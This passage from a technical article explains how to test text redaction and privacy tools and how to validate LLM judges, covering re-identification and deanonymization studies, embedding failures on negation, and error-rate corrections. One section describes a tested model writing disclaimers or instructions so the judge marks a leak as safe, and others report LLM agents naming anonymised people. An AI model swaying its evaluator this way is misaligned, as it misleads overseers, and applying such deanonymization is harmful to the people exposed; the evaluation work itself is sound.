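2. The attacker receives three of these claims, chosen at random and paraphrased. They stand for what an acquaintance might know.
3. An embedding model finds the closest match for each claim in the redacted data. The record with the most matches becomes the linked record.
4. An LLM judge rates how well the linked record supports the original claims, from 1 (identical information) to 3 (no support). The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged.

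If the linked record fully supports one claim, partly supports another and omits a third, the score is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. A higher score means more privacy.

Xin and colleagues used patient descriptions from medical exam questions (MedQA) and real conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat). In every column of the table, 0 means that everything leaked and 1 means that nothing did. Azure is Microsoft's commercial redaction tool. In iterative rewriting, a model repeatedly tries to infer personal attributes and rewrites the text to hide them. The synthetic records come from a model fine-tuned on the originals.

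| Method | Identifier check, MedQA | ROUGE-L, MedQA | Semantic score, MedQA | Semantic score, WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No redaction | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Azure | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Redaction and paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Iterative rewriting | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Synthetic records | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Azure's output scores almost perfectly on the identifier check, but its semantic score is only 0.26, from which Xin and colleagues conclude that 74% of the information remains. The identifier check also relies on Azure's own detector to find the identifiers, so it can't count any that the detector missed.

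The 74% is hard to interpret without a baseline. An attacker who has only the three claims, and not the data, scores about 0.80 on MedQA and 0.65 on WildChat, because some facts can be inferred from others. Unredacted MedQA text scores 0.15 instead of 0, partly because the linking step picks the wrong record 8% of the time. Measured on MedQA's useful range of about 0.15 to 0.80, Azure left (0.80 − 0.26)/(0.80 − 0.15), or 83%, of the leak in place.

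The same baseline changes the result for synthetic text. On WildChat, the synthetic records' score of 0.83 is above the baseline, so the linked record revealed less than the attacker already knew. On MedQA, the score of 0.52 suggests a substantial leak, but some of it may be coincidence. In one example, the original patient is 23 and the linked synthetic patient is 21, and both are women who hear voices and don't drink. The scorer counts these similarities as leaks, although they could have come from another patient with the same disorder.

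A control group would help here. In *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, which deals with tables instead of text, Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) run the same attack on people whose records the generator never saw. Success against those people can only come from patterns in the population.

The ROUGE-L column has a different problem, since it gives unredacted text a privacy score of 0.71. Most of this error comes from the linking step, where ROUGE-L often fails to match paraphrased claims to the right record. When Xin and colleagues linked records with a keyword search that favors rare words and used ROUGE-L only for scoring, the score for unredacted text fell to 0.28. Azure's output fell to 0.34, not far from its semantic score. Redacted and paraphrased text still got 0.66, twice its semantic score. A string score can therefore work reasonably well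 for tools that only delete words, but it overstates the protection that rewriting gives.

### Guesses that would have been right anyway

A reader can also infer facts that the text never states. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and sex. Its answers matched the human labels 85.5% of the time. One comment hinted at the writer's location by complaining about waiting for a "hook turn", a maneuver associated with Melbourne. After an Azure tool removed all the place names it detected, GPT-4's accuracy on location was still 55%, down from 86%. Across the attributes tested, redaction lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points where human labelers found the answer easiest to spot, but by only 8 where they found it hardest.

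The main results don't include a baseline for guessing without the comments. This hardly matters for location, since few people could name a stranger's city by chance, but it matters much more for sex, which GPT-4 got right 98% of the time. If most of the users were men, always answering "male" would also score well. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) shows that raw accuracy can be misleading, because always guessing the most common value beat three published attacks in three of four comparisons on census and hospital data.

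Suppose a tester wants to know whether 1,000 redacted posts reveal which authors have children. A model given only the forum each post comes from guesses correctly for 60% of the authors. When it is also given the posts, it is correct for 70%. Only the 10-point increase is evidence of leakage, so a report that 70% of the posts leaked the answer would overstate it.

Giomi and colleagues divide such a difference by the largest improvement that was possible. Their comparison uses people outside the data, but the formula also works with a guesser who has no text:

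R = (accuracy with text − accuracy without text) / (1 − accuracy without text)

Here R = 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. This is the expected result if a quarter of the posts revealed the answer and the rest contained no clue, since 250 + 0.6 × 750 = 700. Weak clues in every post could produce the same average, so a tester should read the posts where the text changed the guess.

Small samples make the difference unreliable. With 100 posts, a 10-point gain could mean that 20 guesses changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

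The baseline guesser should have all the information the attacker would have without the text, because a guesser with less makes the text look more revealing than it is. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) also lets the baseline learn statistical patterns from the original data.

Testers who write their own test documents can avoid the problem. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) assigns the secret attribute at random, which breaks its link to everything else about the person. If a coin flip decides whether each invented patient smokes, guesses made without the text will be right about half the time.

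Some testers instead try to discourage guessing. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model to avoid relying on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the text doesn't support an inference. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) has the model rate its certainty, with separate levels for a subjective guess, an indirect clue and clear evidence. These instructions should reduce lucky guesses, but they depend on the model's own account of its reasons, so they don't replace a baseline. *You Only Anonymize* also runs the same prompt on the original text, which shows how much the redaction achieved. If the model in the example above had been right about 90% of the authors when given the unredacted posts, redaction would have removed 20 of the 30 points of leakage.

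### Naming the person

Lucky guesses are much less of a problem when the attacker has to name someone. The main false positive is then a wrong name, so studies report both the share of targets found and precision, the share of the attacker's identifications that are correct.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, for a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues warn that these users are easier to identify than most because they weren't hiding their identities. In a separate experiment, they matched forum accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, their method found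 45.1% of the users, while an adaptation of an older technique that doesn't use language models found 0.1%.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. The best five of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then took 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved and masked the names in them with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool. Average accuracy on these interviews fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one of 12 configurations still succeeded on 85% of them. Cutting off web search isn't enough either, because three open models identified 15% to 28% of the people in the full set without it.

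The results also show that scoring only the final answers can miss a leak, so a tester should read the search logs too. When told not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody in its answers, but its searches had turned up the person's name for 62% of the interviews.

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) object to counting removed identifiers because the count treats a date of birth and a gender as equally revealing. Their benchmark, *RAT-Bench*, uses GPT-4.1 to infer personal details from redacted text about invented people. If the model recovers a direct identifier, such as a name or phone number, the person counts as identified. Otherwise, census data is used to estimate the chance that the recovered details point to the right person in the US population, and the person counts as identified if that chance is above 20%. A lucky guess of a common value has little effect on this estimate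 because many people share that value.

| Method | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Iterative rewriting, full list of attributes | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Iterative rewriting, partial list | 44% | 64% | 22% |

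Iterative rewriting works very well when the list of attributes to hide matches the ones in the test, and much less well when the list is incomplete. Results from a tool tuned on one benchmark's list may therefore not carry over to real documents. Small differences in the last column may be noise. The output of one tool not shown here scored 37%, higher than the unredacted text.

### The cost of stronger rewriting

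A privacy score needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness, because deleting all the text would protect everyone. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) rewrote 53 real interviews that an earlier attack had matched to particular people. To measure usefulness, they used 4,758 pairs, each made up of a fact about the interviewee and a research finding, and calculated the share that an LLM judge could still recover. Their own method, AURA, searches the web to find out which details are risky, then rewrites only the passages that contain them.

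| Method | Interviewees identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Pairs of facts recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 40 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 33 of 53 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 18 of 53 | 87.0% |
| Iterative rewriting | 12 of 53 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 7 of 53 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, weak noise | 10 of 53 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, strong noise | 0 of 53 | 0.0% |

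AURA protects more people than iterative rewriting and keeps more of the content. Its usefulness score is low partly because each scored pair combines a research finding with a fact about the interviewee, and AURA is designed to hide such facts. The findings alone survived 97.5% of the time, but about a quarter of the pairs were lost, which matters to anyone studying how findings vary with people's backgrounds.

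String similarity can completely miss this damage to the text. Wen and Li also tried replacing identifying details with false ones. This changed less than 1% of the characters and cut average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but it introduced false statements into the interviews. In a medical note, an equally small change could replace one diagnosis with another.

### A guarantee that needs no similarity score

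If one attack fails, another may still succeed. Giomi and colleagues note that attacks give a lower bound on the risk, while differential privacy gives an upper bound. When differential privacy is applied to a synthetic dataset, it limits how much any one record can influence the dataset. That limit holds however a reader interprets the text, including by translating it or searching the web, so nobody has to choose a matching rule or a threshold.

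The published data can increase an attacker's estimated odds that a particular record was included by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring a small failure probability that many methods allow. An attacker who starts out 10% sure that the record was included can become at most 23% sure if ε is 1, and 69% sure if ε is 3. If ε is 1,024, the factor has 445 digits, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

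Xin and colleagues nevertheless measured a semantic score of 0.90 on MedQA with ε = 1,024. The poor quality of the synthetic text might explain this score, though the formal guarantee can't. A model given the synthetic patient descriptions answered 42% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 44% with no description. Coherence fell from 3.48 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. They tested only one method, based on the small model GPT-2, and note that newer methods may lose less quality.

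A tester also has to check whether a privacy guarantee covers each token or the whole text. The random word replacement in the previous table is differentially private for each token separately, with ε = 10 at the strong setting. Over a 1,000-token interview, the ε values add up to 10,000, so the guarantee for the interview as a whole is weak. The table still shows zero identifications because the judge could recover nothing from the text.

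*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, is official guidance on judging claims about differential privacy. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that, and it doesn't stop readers from learning about groups. If a dataset shows that most harbor pilots drink heavily, a reader may suspect that a particular pilot does too, even if that pilot's records were never in the data.

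## Checking that a meaning-based scorer is accurate

Most tests for memorized or leaked text need a matching rule, though a formal privacy guarantee does not. A semantic rule relies on a second model to compare the texts, and that model makes mistakes. The tester has to find out how often it is wrong, and on what kinds of text, before trusting its results.

### What cosine similarity misses

Embedding models give similar vectors to texts that share a topic, even if one denies the other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that additional funding may be available for Fulbright scholars. A version that differed in two words but was still affirmative had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Adding only "not" gave a similarity of 0.98, so any threshold low enough to accept the affirmative version would also accept the negation.

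*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces embedding models' trouble with negation to how they learn. They represent words by their context, and a statement and its negation tend to appear in similar contexts. The problem also affects short sentences. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a headline about polar bear research and obesity with a negated version and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Most of the general-purpose models failed to score the paraphrase well above the negation. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the model's own answer was the only text closer to the reference answer than the reference answer's negation.

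*Sentence Smith* (2025) automatically edits sentences to change their meaning in specific ways. Embedding models handled antonyms and reversed statements poorly. They made the fewest errors when a broader term replaced a narrower one, as when "animal" replaces "dog".

Changed numbers probably cause similar trouble, since "the fare is £45.50" and "the fare is £54.50" occur in the same contexts. A program can catch these cases by extracting the numbers from both texts and comparing them exactly.

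Embeddings are still useful for ranking candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues generated duplicates and found that cosine similarity usually separated them from other pairs better than ROUGE-L or n-gram overlap did.

### A threshold fits only one model

The meaning of a cosine value also depends on the embedding model. Tacheny explains in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) that each model's scores fall within a narrow range specific to that model, so the same threshold can accept most pairs with one model and few with another.

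A similarity threshold that suits one embedding model may not suit another. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark of idioms matched across languages, two embedding models gave strongly correlated scores (0.81) for 18,785 pairs, but the number of pairs above the same threshold differed substantially. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each embedding model, and the highest is 1.73 times the lowest.

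Tacheny collects human similarity ratings for a set of sentence pairs and fits an increasing function that converts each model's cosine similarity to the human scale. After this conversion, a single threshold selected pairs of similar quality for all six models in the study. The scale depends on who gave the ratings, and the values shifted between two datasets with different ratings.

This calibration can't fix the problem with negation, because an increasing function keeps scores in the same order. If the negated grant announcement scores higher than the harmless edit before calibration, it will still score higher afterwards.

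### Direction and length in entailment models

Entailment works in one direction at a time. Suppose the reference answer is "Montenegro writes historical fiction".

| Model's answer | Reference follows from answer? | Answer follows from reference? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Montenegro is a writer of historical fiction" | yes | yes |
| "Montenegro writes historical fiction set in Chile" | yes | no |
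| "Montenegro writes fiction" | no | yes |
| "Montenegro writes fantasy" | no | no |

Reisizadeh and colleagues check whether the reference follows from the model's answer. This suits a leak test, because an answer that reveals the secret and adds something else should still count. If they checked whether the answer follows from the reference, the vague answer "Montenegro writes fiction" would count as a leak, and an answer with added detail would not. To check whether two texts are paraphrases, a tester needs to confirm that each follows from the other.

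The length of the reference also affects the result. A five-fact reference follows from an answer only if the answer supports all five facts. If a model gets each fact right 80% of the time, independently, it will pass a strict check on 80% of one-fact references but only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of five-fact references, so the longer references would make it look as if it had forgotten more. Checking each fact separately avoids this and also shows partial leaks.

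### How judges vary

An LLM judge can take negation, numbers and other languages into account, but its verdict depends on its prompt. Spiesberger and colleagues used a different prompt for each of their two programming benchmarks. Under the MBPP prompt, a training task that covers only part of the test task is not a duplicate. The CodeForces prompt is looser. It has the judge decide whether the problems are related, and a training problem that solves a significant part of the test problem counts. Some of the difference between the two benchmarks' results may therefore come from the prompts.

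The judge's grading scale matters too. Reisizadeh and colleagues ask the judge for a yes or no on TOFU, and for a grade from 1 to 3 on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A 2 means that the answer gives relevant knowledge without directly supporting the correct option. The same model answers therefore give different leak rates depending on whether a 2 counts as a leak.

Accuracy also varies with the judge and with the model whose answers it reads. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured both effects on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The measure is Youden's J:

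J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects. Youden's J is the sum of the two minus 1, so a perfect judge has a J of 1 and one that guesses has a J of 0.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
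| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's biology answers, but much better at marking Qwen's. Marking exams is a different task from detecting leaks, so these results may not apply to leak detection. But they show that a judge's overall accuracy figure can hide large differences in how well it marks different models' answers.

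A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair. Spiesberger and colleagues ran theirs ten times on each pair in a test set and measured the agreement between runs with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP. High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

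Singh and colleagues report that about 1% of calls to the scorer failed or returned something other than yes or no, and they dropped the affected samples. This hardly changes the result for a model that leaks half of the answers, but it could matter for one that leaks 1%. A tester can show the possible effect by counting all the missing verdicts first as leaks and then as safe answers.

### Misleading text in the answer

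The judge reads whatever the tested model wrote, so claims or instructions in that text can influence the verdict. An answer might reveal a secret and then add "This reply contains nothing confidential", or include an instruction to mark it as safe. A developer could train a model to write such sentences.

It can also happen by accident. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, a model correctly stated a fictional author's identity, then said several times that the answer came from public information and was not an endorsement. The judge scored the response 0.190, just below the 0.2 needed to count as a leak. A tester can check for this weakness by adding disclaimers and instructions to known leaks and seeing whether the verdicts change.

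A second judge helps less if it sees the first one's reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues had a second model review the first judge's verdict, and gave it the first judge's explanation with a warning that it might be wrong. The explanation could still have steered the second model towards the same mistake. Withholding the explanation would have made the second verdict more independent.

### An audit of 190 pairs

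Spiesberger and colleagues checked their first judge against 190 hand-labelled pairs. The table shows how often the judge accepted each kind of pair as a duplicate. The judge should have accepted the first three kinds and rejected the others.

| Human label | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-verbatim copy | 100% | 100% |
| Same task in other words | 100% | 96.5% |
| Training task includes the test task | 69.6% | 83.5% |
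| Training task covers only part of the test task | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Shared technique only | 0% | not used |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge accepted at least 96% of the copies and restatements. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training task included the test task. It accepted at most 5.5% of any kind of non-duplicate.

Most of these rates come from only 20 or 23 pairs, and the 100% for near-verbatim MBPP copies comes from a single pair. The 4.3% for CodeForces is one pair out of 23. Even if a scorer makes no errors on 23 unrelated pairs, its true error rate could be as high as 12%. The 5.5% for MBPP is 11 of 200 verdicts, but there were ten verdicts on each of 20 pairs, so two difficult pairs could account for all 11.

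The audit also has no separate category for pairs of different problems that the same algorithm solves. These were the most common kind of match in the search of Olmo 3's data, making up 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs. A high acceptance rate for restatements doesn't show that people would agree with the judge about these pairs.

### An audit of ten answers

Gupta and colleagues, whose attacks recovered material from unlearned models, had one person label ten of the replies. The annotator saw the question, reference answer, prompt and reply, but not the judge's score or the unlearning method. The judge and the annotator agreed on seven of the ten. These are six of the replies:

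| Model's reply | Annotator | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author's sex, almost word for word | leak | 0.953 |
| Parents' occupations, both wrong | no leak | 0.739 |
| Literary prize, word for word after a short preamble | leak | 0.646 |
| Literary themes, word for word after a short preamble | leak | 0.412 |
| Author's genre, wrong | no leak | 0.213 |
| Author's identity, correct but with repeated disclaimers | leak | 0.190 |

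The wrong answer about the parents listed the father as an architect and the mother as a journalist, when in the reference they were a florist and a game developer. It still scored higher than two replies that contained the full reference answer. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because no threshold classifies more than eight of the ten correctly.

Gupta and colleagues point out that seven out of ten isn't an estimate of the judge's accuracy, because they chose the ten replies to cover different methods, attacks and scores. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

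They also compared the judge's scores with ROUGE-L for all 1,280 replies and found a correlation of 0.924. They take this as evidence that the judge is accurate, but it could equally mean that the judge makes the same mistakes as ROUGE-L. The wrong answer about the parents has 15 words and shares 11 of them, in order, with the 14-word reference. Its ROUGE-L F1 is therefore 22/29, or 0.76, close to the judge's 0.739. The judge seems to have given this answer a high score because it follows the same template as the reference.

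In 27 cases, the judge gave a score above 0.6 and ROUGE-L was below 0.4. Some of these may be reworded leaks that ROUGE-L missed, but others could be errors by the judge. Gupta and colleagues didn't count cases where ROUGE-L was high and the judge's score was low. Neither count would include the answer about the parents, because both scores were high, and an error that two scorers share can be found only by comparing their scores with human labels.

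### When true matches are rare

The effect of a 5.5% error rate depends on how common true matches are. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate a given MBPP problem. The table compares a judge that reads all 10,000 items with one that reads only 100 candidates, 40 of them duplicates, selected by an embedding search. It assumes that the judge wrongly accepts 5.5% of non-duplicates in both cases and finds 80% of the duplicates among the candidates.

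| | All items | Preselected candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 10,000 | 100 |
| True duplicates | 4 | 40 |
| Correct flags | at most 4 | 32 |
| Wrong flags | about 550 | about 3 |
| Share of flags that are correct | under 1% | about 91% |

The judge is equally strict in both columns. Almost all of its flags in the first column are wrong because there are 2,499 non-duplicates for every duplicate. Preselection removes most of the non-duplicates before judging, but it also removes any duplicates that the embedding search ranks too low.

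The 5.5% is probably too pessimistic for a whole corpus, since most items have nothing to do with the test problem. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 counted as duplicates, so the false positive rate on such pairs must also be below 1%. But even a 1% rate would produce 100 wrong flags alongside 4 duplicates. For half the flags to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.04%.

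The same calculation applies to the smaller classifier trained for MBPP. In its validation set, a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. It flagged 125 of the 140 duplicates and 3 of the 420 other pairs, so 97.7% of its flags were correct. If only 4 in 10,000 items were duplicates, the same error rates would give between 3 and 4 correct flags and about 71 wrong ones, so only about 5% would be correct. The labels in this validation set also came from the LLM judge, so the classifier inherits any mistakes the judge made.

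Unlearning tests have the same problem when unlearning works well. If a model leaks in 1% of its answers, a judge that catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 5.5% of safe answers will flag about 6.2% of all answers, and about 87% of those flags will be wrong.

### A validation procedure

A tester can find these problems before publishing a result by checking the scorer against human labels:

1. Write down what counts as a match, with examples of borderline cases, before looking at any results.
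2. Draw a random sample from each group of interest, such as pairs the scorer accepted and pairs it rejected. Have two people label every pair without seeing the scorer's verdict, and record how often they agree before they settle their differences.
3. Add hard negatives and translated positives.
4. Report the false positive rate and the false negative rate separately for each kind of text and each model tested.
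5. Correct the estimated share of matches for both error rates.
6. Keep the scorer's version, prompt and settings fixed. Repeat the check on the labelled set if any of them changes.

The written rule has to settle the cases that people would otherwise decide differently. For a leak test, it might count an answer as a leak if it names the right city, even without the country, but not if it names only the country. If the two annotators still disagree often, the rule is too vague for any scorer to match reliably.

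The labels are less useful if the annotators know what the scorer decided. Singh and colleagues had six people check their judge on 360 answers, and all six agreed with one another on 96.7% of them. But the annotators saw the judge's verdict and only had to say whether it was correct, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The 96.7% also measures agreement among the annotators, not the judge's accuracy.

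Hard negatives should include a negated sentence, a changed number, and an answer that follows the reference's wording but gets the fact wrong. Useful positives include translations, which test whether the scorer recognizes the same content in another language, and correct answers surrounded by disclaimers. The tester should report results on these cases separately, because they are much more common in the test set than in ordinary data and would distort the overall error rates.

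Fixing the judge's version requires recording the specific release as well as the product name. Singh and colleagues identify their judge as a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the provider withdraws that release, other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, but they can measure a replacement's accuracy on the same labelled answers if the tester has published them.

### Calculating error rates from a stratified sample

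A sample that contains equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers needs weighting. Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 answers as leaks. People check 100 of the flagged answers and find 65 real leaks, then check 100 of the 880 unflagged answers and find one.

This implies about 78 leaks among the flagged answers and 9 among the rest, or 87 in total. The judge catches about 78 of the 87 leaks, a sensitivity of 90%. It passes about 871 of 913 safe answers, a specificity of 95%.

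Without weighting, the 200 labels would give very different results. Sensitivity would appear to be 98%, because the judge flagged 65 of the 66 leaks in the sample, and specificity would appear to be 74%, because it passed 99 of the 134 safe answers. Both figures are wrong because flagged answers make up a far larger share of the sample than of the full set.

The estimate of missed leaks is also uncertain because it is based on a single leak found among 100 unflagged answers. The true rate could be as high as about 5%, which would mean nearly 50 missed leaks instead of 9. Checking more of the unflagged answers would narrow this range.

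### Correcting the count

Once the error rates are known, a tester can correct the share of matches in later results. Let θ be the true share, p the share that the judge flags, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge flags true matches at rate q₁ and non-matches at rate 1 − q₀, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

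θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. Suppose the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 9% of the answers from a later version of the model. The corrected leak rate is (0.09 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 4.7%. Between the two versions, the flagged share fell by a quarter, from 12% to 9%, but the estimated leak rate fell by about 43%, from 8.2% to 4.7%.

If the judge flagged only 3% of answers, the formula would give a negative number. False positives alone could then explain the flags, and the tester should report an estimate of zero with an upper limit.

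Correcting for a scorer's errors can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated 4 in 10,000 because they found that 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94.5%, the corrected share would be 0.345/0.745, or 46%. This supports their view that the estimate is conservative for MBPP, as long as those error rates hold for the candidates they searched.

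The raw share of matches can be too high or too low, depending on how common true matches are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it is too high when the true share θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above that value. For the judge in the leak example, that value is one third, so the raw share overstates any true leak rate below one third.

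### How many labels, and of which kind

The corrected figure needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. If n is the number of answers the judge scored, and people labelled m₁ true matches and m₀ non-matches, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Suppose the 4.7% estimate comes from 1,000 answers, and the error rates come from 200 known leaks and 200 known safe answers. The 95% interval is about 4.7% plus or minus 4.0 points. Splitting the same 400 labels into 50 leaks and 350 safe answers narrows it to plus or minus 3.3 points. When leaks are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so most of the labels should go to safe answers.

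Lee and colleagues recommend using a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to decide how to divide the rest. They also add a few imaginary cases to each count to make the interval more reliable for small samples.

Any correction divides by J, so when J is low, small errors in the other inputs change the estimate a lot. Fiedler measured a J of 0.094 for Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers. At that value, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by about 11 points.

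### Comparing two models with one judge

A judge's error rates may differ between models, as Fiedler's results show, so measuring them once may not be enough. Lee and colleagues show that the correction for these errors remains valid when the share of correct answers changes, provided that the error rates stay the same.

Suppose two unlearned models each leak in 10% of their answers, and the judge catches 90% of the leaks from both. It wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe answers but 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes fluent false answers that resemble the reference. The judge then flags 13.5% of the first model's answers and 22.5% of the second's. If the tester uses the first model's error rates to correct both figures, the estimated leak rates are 10% and about 21%, although the true rate is 10% for both.

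In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, sharing error rates in this way led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. The same mistake is a real risk when ranking unlearning methods, because the answers they produce range from refusals to gibberish to plausible inventions.

The safest approach is to label a random sample from each model. Fiedler finds that an estimator called PPI++ then works better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge is weak:

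θ = share of matches in the labelled sample + λ · (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

If people find leaks in 8% of a labelled sample, and the judge flags 13% of that sample but 12% of all answers, the estimate with λ = 1 is 7%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, λ is close to 0, and the estimate is close to the share of the labelled sample in which people found leaks.
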